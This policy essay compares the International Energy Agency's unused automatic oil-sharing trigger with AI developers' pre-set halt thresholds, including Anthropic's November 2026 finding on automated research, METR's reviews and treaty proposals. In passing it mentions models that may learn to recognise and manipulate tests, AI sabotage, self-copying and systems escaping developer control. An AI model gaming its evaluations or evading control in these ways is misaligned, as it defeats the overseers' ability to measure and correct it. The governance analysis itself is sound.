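Members' stocks covered 109 days of net imports in 1975, 113 in 1979, 138 in 1980 and 193 at their peak in 1986, before falling to 168 in 1994. The rise between 1979 and 1980 fits governments' shift from trying to reduce demand in early 1979 to using stocks in October 1980.

These figures overstate how much oil members added, because they divide stocks by the previous year's imports. If imports fall by a fifth, 109 days become 136 even if nobody stores another barrel, and imports did fall in the early 1980s. The figures also include company stocks. In August 1990, governments owned or controlled only about 30 of the 99 days of consumption in storage. But these were the stocks they could most easily put on the market, and they had grown considerably by 1984, according to the Secretariat.

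Horwich and Weimer argued that tankers already carry oil to whoever pays the world price, even during an embargo on one country. A government would therefore claim oil under the treaty only if the oil was cheaper that way. On this view, sharing oil at the market price is pointless, and sharing it for less makes one group of consumers subsidize another. Because the treaty was vague about price, they thought many members would want the subsidy.

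Sweden's experience fits this argument, since the oil seems to have arrived once Swedish prices rose. The argument is weaker when a country cannot pay, as with Turkey in 1980, or when governments block exports, because tankers then cannot move oil to where it is short. European countries restricted exports in 1973, and in 2026 President Trump threatened to ban exports of American diesel.

Horwich and Weimer were also writing after a decade of oil allocation inside the United States. Wholesalers had to sell each customer the same percentage of their supplies as in 1972. When the 1979 shortage began, officials hastily moved the base year to 1978, but they allowed exceptions that distorted the seasonal pattern, and holiday areas ran badly short of petrol that summer. Meanwhile, motorists cut their petrol use without planners assigning the cuts. In surveys in New York State, they reported using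 6 percent less, equal to the whole shortfall. Households with more than two cars made half of the savings.

Critics with this experience saw an international formula based on past consumption as the same mistake on a larger scale. Horwich joined the Department of Energy as an adviser on contingency planning in January 1984, six months before members adopted CERM at American urging. *Responding to International Oil Crises* (Weimer and Horwich, 1988) then extended the assessment to the IEA's whole emergency programme, including the record of demand restraint and the rules for building and releasing stocks.

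The agency and the oil industry also moved away from formal sharing. Oil companies told an IEA conference in 1996 that they were sceptical of sharing but could accept it as a last resort. Robert Priddle, then the IEA's executive director, told Oil & Gas Journal in 1999 that the agency relied less on formal measures early in a crisis and that stocks were "the mainstay of the system, for they reassure".

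It is hard to say how much of the change came from larger stocks and how much from faith in markets, because the two grew together. Either could also explain why governments responded in 1990–91 and 2026 by selling oil and letting buyers compete for it. Two episodes favour the market explanation. In 1979, stocks were low, but governments still preferred talks with companies and higher prices in Sweden to sharing. In 1995, they moved further from sharing even though stock cover had fallen from its peak, but this is weak evidence because cover was still far above the required 90 days.

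Neither explanation accounts for the loss of the automatic start. Governments that disliked allocation could still have agreed to sell a set amount of oil whenever supplies fell by a set percentage. Some of the strongest believers in markets wanted something close to this. Horwich and Weimer called for a scheme to ensure that the United States used its reserve in time. Donald Hodel, the energy secretary, told Congress in February 1984 that the market "needs to know in advance" that early, large sales were the general policy. Resources' *International Planning for Future Oil Crises*, by the economists Douglas Bohi and Michael Toman, quotes his testimony and explains why other governments resisted.

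Most members did not want to pay for large stocks and thought their own stocks were too small to matter. Germany and Japan had substantial reserves but produced little or no oil, so they wanted to restrain demand first and keep the reserves for later. Hodel feared that if the United States sold oil while its allies held on to theirs, it would be making them "a partial gift". Governments with such different plans could agree to meet and consult, but not to a fixed release.

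### A deterrent or a last resort

No group of exporters has repeated the 1973 embargo on a similar scale. Successful deterrence could explain this, but so could other causes. A 1997 Oil & Gas Journal editorial called the sharing programme effective "only as a bluff" and argued that the bluff was losing value, because exporters by then had more to lose from using oil politically and the market could replace more of what they withheld.

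None of the major crises began as an attempt to coerce the importers, so they do not settle the matter. A revolution stopped Iran's exports in 1978. In 1990, the importing countries themselves joined the ban on Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil. In 2026, Iran was under attack, and the prospect of IEA members sharing oil was unlikely to influence its actions much.

The editorial also suggested that the agency would hesitate to use the system because members might refuse to share. If so, the need to keep the system credible as a deterrent could itself discourage activation. Exporters may believe the promise to share while it is untested, but they would stop believing it if members openly broke it.

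The idea that sharing was a last resort is easier to test. The founders saw it as their first defence against a serious disruption, and the treaty provided for it to operate together with the reserves from the start. By the 1990s, officials and companies described it as something to use after other measures had failed. Members did not visibly turn to it even in 2026, after a supply loss several times larger than those of 1979 or 1990.

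A defender of the trigger can reply that members still had stocks to sell, so the time to activate it had not come. That position is coherent, but the defender needs to say when that time would come. Otherwise, any record of disuse is consistent with it. The only real test would be a large loss of supply after members had used up most of their reserves.

### The case for deciding in advance

Economists call the general problem the choice between rules and discretion. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, showed that a government free to choose the best policy at every moment can end up worse off than one bound by a rule. In one of its examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But people expect it to change its mind once there are houses to protect, so they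 build anyway.

Oil sharing has a similar structure. Before a crisis, members gain from a mutual promise to share, because none knows which of them will run short. Once the crisis begins, those with oil gain by keeping it. If everyone expects that, each country starts hoarding at the first sign of trouble. An automatic trigger is meant to stop members from deciding again, during the crisis, whether to share.

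By this reasoning, the speed of the 2022 and 2026 releases is not a fair test of deciding case by case, because selling stocks suited most governments. They would probably disagree over who should give up oil at least as much as they did over Libya in 2011, and delay would most hurt the countries with the least oil.

Bohi and Toman thought the IEA's plan was largely obsolete, but they gave a good argument for its principle. They wrote in Resources that governments have to agree beforehand because cooperation is hard to achieve in the middle of a crisis. The larger importers seemed willing to cooperate, but only if they were sure that enough others would. Binding obligations, backed by the formula's penalty for failing to save oil, offer more of that assurance than CERM does.

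The defenders can also point to the stockholding rule, which did work. Members had oil to release because the treaty required them to store it before anyone knew what the next crisis would be. Compliance was never perfect. In June 1995, six countries held less than the required 90 days of stocks, and the Governing Board asked them for timetables for complying. But governments mostly kept this promise, perhaps because they could pay for the stocks gradually in quiet years, whereas the promise to share would have come due all at once, during a shortage.

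Whether a rule is worthwhile depends on the cost of two kinds of error: sharing oil needlessly, and failing to share when it is necessary. If governments never share needlessly when they decide for themselves, the rule is better when

**share of triggers that need sharing × chance that governments fail to act × cost of failing > share that do not need it × cost of needless sharing**

Suppose that sharing is needed in four out of five supply losses above 7 percent, that needless sharing costs members $10 billion, and that failing to share when it is needed costs them $50 billion. A rule that always triggers sharing above 7 percent then costs an average of $2 billion per crisis. Deciding case by case costs an average of $40 billion multiplied by the chance that governments fail to share when they need to, so the rule is better if that chance is more than one in twenty. If large oil stocks reduce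 the cost of failure to $10 billion, the break-even chance rises to one in four.

These invented numbers illustrate how growing stocks could have weakened the case for both sharing oil and starting it automatically. With larger stocks, governments could disagree for longer without running short. By the same reasoning, the automatic rule becomes more valuable again as stocks run down, which is the strongest reason for keeping the treaty in force.

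### Keeping the right to decide

The opposite argument is that parties to a long agreement cannot describe every situation in advance, so they also have to settle who decides when the text does not fit. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), called this power "residual rights of control". Governments kept some of it in the sharing system, where they could vote to stop or change the measures, and almost all of it in CERM.

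Much of the later history supports governments' preference for deciding case by case. The negotiators of 1974 could not have known how much spot trade would grow, or how much the type of oil would matter in 2011 and 2026.

But governments also wanted discretion in cases they had foreseen. The treaty covered a shortage like Sweden's, and the IEA had rehearsed a partial blockage of the Strait of Hormuz in 1983, so members knew what kinds of events might occur. However, they had not settled whether they would still want to share oil when one happened, which is a different problem from gaps in the treaty.

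The IEA's members gave up most of their power to block the oil-sharing measures, but the rule still depended on a finding by officials who answered to them. Colgan and colleagues write that the Secretariat "has refrained from using its authority" to activate sharing in past emergencies. As long as nobody triggered the rule, governments did not have to break it or vote against it. This also complicates simple theories of rules, in which a rule binds because the government gives up its choice.

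Governments were also cautious about binding commitments outside the treaty. Scott recalled in 1980 that the March 1979 pledge on oil demand included no legal obligations or national limits because governments would not accept them. They were similarly reluctant over coal, and Scott expected them to make treaty commitments only after weaker measures had proved insufficient, as had happened with oil in 1973. But when the 1979 pledge failed, the only binding commitment members made was to hold a meeting.

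Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a study of how states cooperate without a dominant power to enforce the rules, suggests why governments still valued the agency. Keohane argued that international institutions help mainly by providing information, making agreements easier to reach and making other governments' behaviour easier to predict. He judged the IEA ineffective in 1979 but more useful in 1980, when it encouraged governments and companies not to compete for scarce oil. John Mitchell of the Royal Institute of International Affairs made much the same point in *Oil & Gas Journal* in 1999, saying that the agency works through moral pressure and by reassuring each government that the others are doing the same.

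Higher stocks may account for much of the difference between 1979 and 1980, but Keohane's argument explains how members could ignore the treaty's central rule for decades and still find the organisation worth keeping. Colgan and colleagues argue that international institutions change only when powerful members are seriously dissatisfied, which would help explain why members never removed the rule. An unused trigger did little harm, and amending the treaty would have required unanimity.

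Members did make some plans in advance. Besides the January 1991 plan, Bamberger describes one from December 1999 for possible computer failures at the turn of the millennium, and another that the Board adopted soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and replaced in October 2002. Each plan dealt with a danger that governments could already identify, and the Board could drop the plan when the danger passed.

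## How pre-set halt triggers for AI are built

A halt trigger for AI has five parts. It needs an indicator, such as the computing power used to train a model or the model's results on a test, and a threshold on that indicator. Someone must have the authority to determine that a developer has crossed the threshold. The rule must name what has to stop, which could be training, release to the public or use inside the company. Finally, someone must be able to lift the halt.

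AI companies wrote most of the existing triggers and apply them to themselves. Few triggers require a company to stop anything. More often, crossing a threshold means adding safeguards or publishing a report.

### The if-then commitments of 2023–2024

The early policies included promises to stop development. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how that policy set out the protections needed at each level of capability and backed them with a commitment to pause development.

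Holden Karnofsky set out the general design in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model gains a specified capability, the developer must have specified protections in place, and must delay the model if those protections are not ready. People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because it places little burden on developers until then.

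At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own thresholds, and no outside body had the power to rule that a company had crossed one.

Anthropic then loosened its policy in stages, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, it turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing instead of stricter protections. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush their evaluations.

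The largest change came on 24 February 2026. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up a binding promise to pause because it expected to regret keeping it, even though such a promise matters most when the company would rather continue.

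### What Anthropic's thresholds now require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | Does it have to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security | No |
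| AI replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | No |
| AI has enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the models' behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | No |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Do ambitious security research, log and monitor AI development, test alignment and safeguards, and publish reviewed reports | Only in two competitive situations |

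In the first of those situations, Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, and Anthropic must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

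Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and one of them has weak protections, which is the situation Anthropic fears most. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it did not commit to doing so.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. If their case for going ahead rests largely on the risks other developers already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, must also approve. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July.

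### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each of three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

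Of the three companies' frameworks, OpenAI's has the plainest duty to stop training, but the threshold is very high. A model reaches "Critical" for self-improvement if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a doubling of the pace. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group. The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it has promised to announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

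The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for AI models. A model reaches one if it makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. The company must then approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it widely in-house. This requirement can hold back a finished model, but it does not require the company to stop training the next one. Google has not reported reaching either level, and the official description of its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as "not reached", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

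### Anthropic's finding of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

A company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. Anthropic has to compare the new rate with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three model generations. AI must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

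Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At the doubled rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold.

Researchers have to become far more than twice as productive to achieve this. Ajeya Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but wrote about the threshold in a personal capacity. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained, capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms also takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

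**speed-up in researchers' work ≈ (speed-up in algorithms)²**

That gives a speed-up of about four to nine times. Cotra put the current figure at around ten, with wide uncertainty, because a faster pace uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A threshold based on doubling productivity would therefore have been met much earlier, and Anthropic had to clarify in April 2026 that it did not mean productivity.

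Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threshold again in July. Under the new definition, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, slow it enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What METR found

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic over how to support such a judgement. In a May review, METR (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also thought Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

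That possibility became the central issue in Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. Anthropic also used the report to disclose a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than twofold.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which in the policy's example would mean a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold.

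METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The dispute was therefore more about whether readers could tell how close Anthropic was to the threshold than about whether it had crossed it.

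Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a second METR study, which covered a longer period. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, they estimated that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

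Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain too.

Outsiders cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

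### What Anthropic did about it

Zinner compared Anthropic's filings for a stock market listing, in which the company's view changed quickly. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the technical report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model itself had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold.

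These last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of research, but the difference affects what Anthropic has to do. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. A finding based on expected progress does not clearly put any existing model in that category. The duty to delay when Anthropic is in the lead is wider, because it also covers models the company will "imminently develop". However, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close.

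The finding therefore did not in itself require a halt. It called for the measures Anthropic had planned for this threshold, some of which were already under way. In April, Anthropic reported that it had launched its ambitious security research projects. The planned logging system would cover all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and models. Anthropic also aimed to find ways around its own safeguards better than all the participants in its public reward programme combined.

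In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. None of these accounts mentions a pause in training or deployment.

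In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article on the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted a different kind of failure, in which a leading company whose model crossed a threshold without seeming harmful would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic did change the definition twice in 2026, but it then made the finding anyway, before it had observed the full effect. It also made the finding in a document for investors, and a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. However, the finding was easier to make because it did not oblige Anthropic to stop.

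Using expected acceleration lets a company act sooner than if it waited for proof, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. But it gives others even less to check. Zinner noted that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

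### Halts that depend on other developers

Anthropic's position is that slowing down should be a joint decision. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a post about AI that builds its own successors. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industrywide pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the company would accept outside evaluators on its premises but would not slow down alone. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

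This kind of conditional halt has two conditions, one about the technology and one about the other developers. The second keeps a careful company from falling behind its competitors, but it also adds something that must be verified. If each company waits for proof that the others will stop, all of them can cross the threshold without any having to halt. An agreement between states could provide that proof through inspections and make the duty to halt binding on everyone.

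The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for further training of an existing model. An international technical body would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The treaty would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer.

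The draft's prohibitions would apply from the start, without waiting for a warning sign, and last until development could continue safely, so states would have to make the hardest decision when they signed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the institute's researchers, also describes an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development. Governments could more easily accept building this switch before they agreed to use it, but they would still have to decide on the halt later, just as IEA members hold oil stocks and decide later whether to release them.

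Calls for red lines leave more details undecided. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. Examples include AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval. A ban on a specific use can be quite clear, but a ban on a capability still needs a test, a threshold and someone to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. The call left those to the negotiators.

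| Trigger | Threshold | Who makes the finding | What must stop | Who can lift the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Doubled rate of progress, or AI able to replace all its researchers | Anthropic | Development and deployment, but only in two competitive situations | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, "Critical" self-improvement | Superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | OpenAI | Further development | OpenAI, once it has adequate safeguards |
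| Google DeepMind, AI research | Substantially faster progress, or full automation of a research team | Google DeepMind | Release and wide internal use | Google DeepMind, by approving a safety case |
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for further training | International technical body | The training run, and prohibited research | Member states |

### Compute, capabilities or incidents

A limit on computing power is the easiest trigger to apply in advance. Developers can estimate the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly above the draft treaty's limit. An inspector could check this before training began, without judging what the model might do.

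But the same amount of computing produces more capability every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what had originally taken 9 × 10²⁴. A fixed limit would allow more capable models each year, so someone would need the power to lower it. Such efficiency gains are also why the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. The European Union's AI Act already has a computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but developers who cross it take on extra duties to assess and report risks and can continue the training run.

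Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, and they do not penalise a large model that is harmless. But their results arrive later, when the developer has already built at least part of the model, and are much easier to dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold then in force, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Its policy also warned that models may learn to recognise and manipulate tests. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how wide the uncertainty can be even with access to internal data. If a rule had required a halt at exactly 2, the choice of statistical method would have determined whether the halt was triggered.

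An incident trigger would respond to an event such as the theft of a powerful model or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Such an event is harder to explain away than a test score, and public concern might make a halt politically easier. The rule would still need to define how serious an incident must be, and companies would have a reason to hide or downplay incidents that could shut them down. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected violations, but if a report is confirmed and involves a serious safety risk, the policy calls for notifying the board and possibly the public, not for a halt.

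Incident triggers also come too late to prevent irreversible harm, so they are better suited to dangers that produce smaller accidents first. For other dangers, training runs above a computing limit could require permission, and permission to continue could depend on capability tests. The developer would have to show that the model was safe before continuing, so an uncertain test result would delay the run.

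## What the oil record implies for AI halt triggers

Writers on AI governance have rarely drawn on the IEA, and those who have focused more on its oil stocks than on its trigger. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* calls for agreements modeled on the IEA's to protect countries whose foreign AI supplier might cut them off. IEA members had to hold reserves and act together in a disruption. The proposed agreements are meant to keep AI available, which is almost the opposite of a halt.

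*International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, takes its examples of emergency response from finance, natural disasters, policing, public health and nuclear accidents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists a review of emergency plans in other fields as research still to be done. Neither applies the 7 percent trigger to an AI halt. The inferences below come from comparing the oil record with the AI triggers, and are based on one treaty and a handful of crises.

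### The indicator

In 1979, oil prices more than doubled while the IEA group's measured supply loss stayed well below the 7 percent trigger. An indicator that officials choose because they can measure it may miss the harm they want to prevent.

AI rules have the same weakness. Regulators use computing power as a proxy for capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. An American executive order, for example, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that models will keep improving even if computing is capped below the amount developers commonly use.

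Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm but harder to compare across companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect from it. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The paper also found too little evidence to justify any numerical threshold for biological weapons.

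The best objection is that a better indicator would have made no difference in 2026, when the group's loss probably did pass 7 percent and the system still stayed off.

There is also a case for a crude number that everyone can see. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) summarises earlier research on groups trying to avoid a catastrophic threshold. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not affect cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain. A treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations at least gives everyone the same line. But it doesn't establish where the danger starts, and a government that puts the danger at 10²⁷ will see the restrictions between the two as a needless sacrifice.

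*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that signs of an approaching threshold could reduce uncertainty about where it lies. For AI, such a sign might be a smaller model that already shows part of the dangerous behaviour. The oil record is still relevant to AI, but only as a warning that a trigger can fail because its indicator is bad. Improving the indicator does not guarantee that anybody will act on it.

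### The finding

Under the IEA's treaty, the Secretariat "shall" make a finding, but the treaty sets no deadline, which leaves room for the Secretariat not to make one. There is no public sign of a finding even in 2026.

Oil & Gas Journal noted in 1999 that the executive director makes these findings, so the duty falls on one official, who works for the governments that would have to act. Those governments can also apply pressure in other ways. According to E&E News' *Trump officials scorned IEA. Now it's helping them navigate an oil crisis*, the agency had faced a warning that the United States would leave unless it returned to its historic focus on energy security. In February 2026, ten days before the war with Iran began, the agency published a summit summary that left out most of the discussion of climate change. Nothing links this dispute to the absence of a finding, but it shows how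 exposed the agency was to pressure from its largest member.

AI companies have even more discretion, because the company that decides whether its model has crossed a threshold is also the one that would have to stop. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a threshold has been crossed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that disagreement over whether a model has crossed a threshold can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations.

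Anthropic's finding of November 2026 is a counterexample, but it did not require a halt. IEA officials also acted quickly when their actions had few automatic consequences. In March 2026, for example, Birol convened the member governments, which obliged them only to talk.

A more serious objection is that a halt need not depend on anyone declaring an emergency. Oil flows all the time, so somebody has to say when the normal rules stop applying. But a regulator can refuse to let a training run start, or approve it for only a few weeks at a time, so that it stops unless inspectors renew the permission.

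The inference therefore applies to triggers that depend on someone raising the alarm, and much less to licences. Inspectors under pressure could still approve runs too readily, but an approval has a date and a signature, so others can challenge it more easily than a failure to make a finding.

### The default

After a finding, at least 23 governments would have had to vote together to stop group-wide oil sharing. This strong protection never mattered because no finding ever led to a vote.

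The reversed vote may have made officials more hesitant to make a finding that would be hard to overturn, though that is speculation. The treaty's text alone, however, implies that a reversed vote helps only after a finding.

An AI treaty would also have trouble copying the voting rule. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British institute Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Neither country is likely to sign a treaty that would let a group of smaller countries keep its laboratories closed. But if each had a veto over a halt, the treaty would have the same defect as the OECD's oil plan in 1973.

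One compromise would be to start the halt automatically and require both countries to agree before lifting it. Either country could then keep the other halted, but only by staying halted itself. Someone would still have to determine that a developer had crossed the threshold before the halt could start.

### The burden

The United States would have owed oil in most disruptions, and of all the members it argued most consistently for other measures. By analogy, whoever leads in AI has the most to lose from a halt and so the most reason to resist one.

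Sweden's case in 1979 is awkward for this inference, because even a very small burden did not win its partners' consent.

The burden of an AI halt could also be easier to share than that of an oil shortage, because a halt can leave everyone's relative position unchanged, while oil sharing always has givers and receivers. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B. If both stop on the same day for a year, A is still six months ahead when they resume. If each must stop only on reaching a certain capability, A stops first and B catches up six months later. Capability thresholds usually work in the second way, so they put the burden on the leader. A simultaneous halt avoids this, but it also stops developers who are far from dangerous capabilities.

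The leader's loss may be smaller than this example suggests. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The employees asked for the tools to slow down, which is a smaller request than a halt.

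Their employers are more cautious about pausing. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing the race.

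So even a supporter of an immediate pause would make continuing it depend on what the rival does. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly argues that any safety pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The inference still holds, and it is strongest for a trigger that stops only the leading developer.

### The alternatives

IEA members came to prefer stock releases, and in 1995 they agreed to consider them before oil sharing. Decision-makers tend to leave a burdensome response until last when an easier one is available.

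AI frameworks already contain such a queue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that will stop only if a model reaches the critical level of risk and "cannot be mitigated". A company that can always propose one more safeguard may never reach that point. In a METR survey of twelve company policies, cited by Anterola and colleagues, eight contained conditions for halting development. Such a condition does not by itself determine how many other measures a company may try first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that frameworks differ in whether their measures include deleting a model's weights or only pausing development.

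A less disruptive response may still be the better one, and using it is not a failure if it works as well as the measure it replaces. Releasing stocks put oil on the market, and good security may remove the danger that would have justified a halt.

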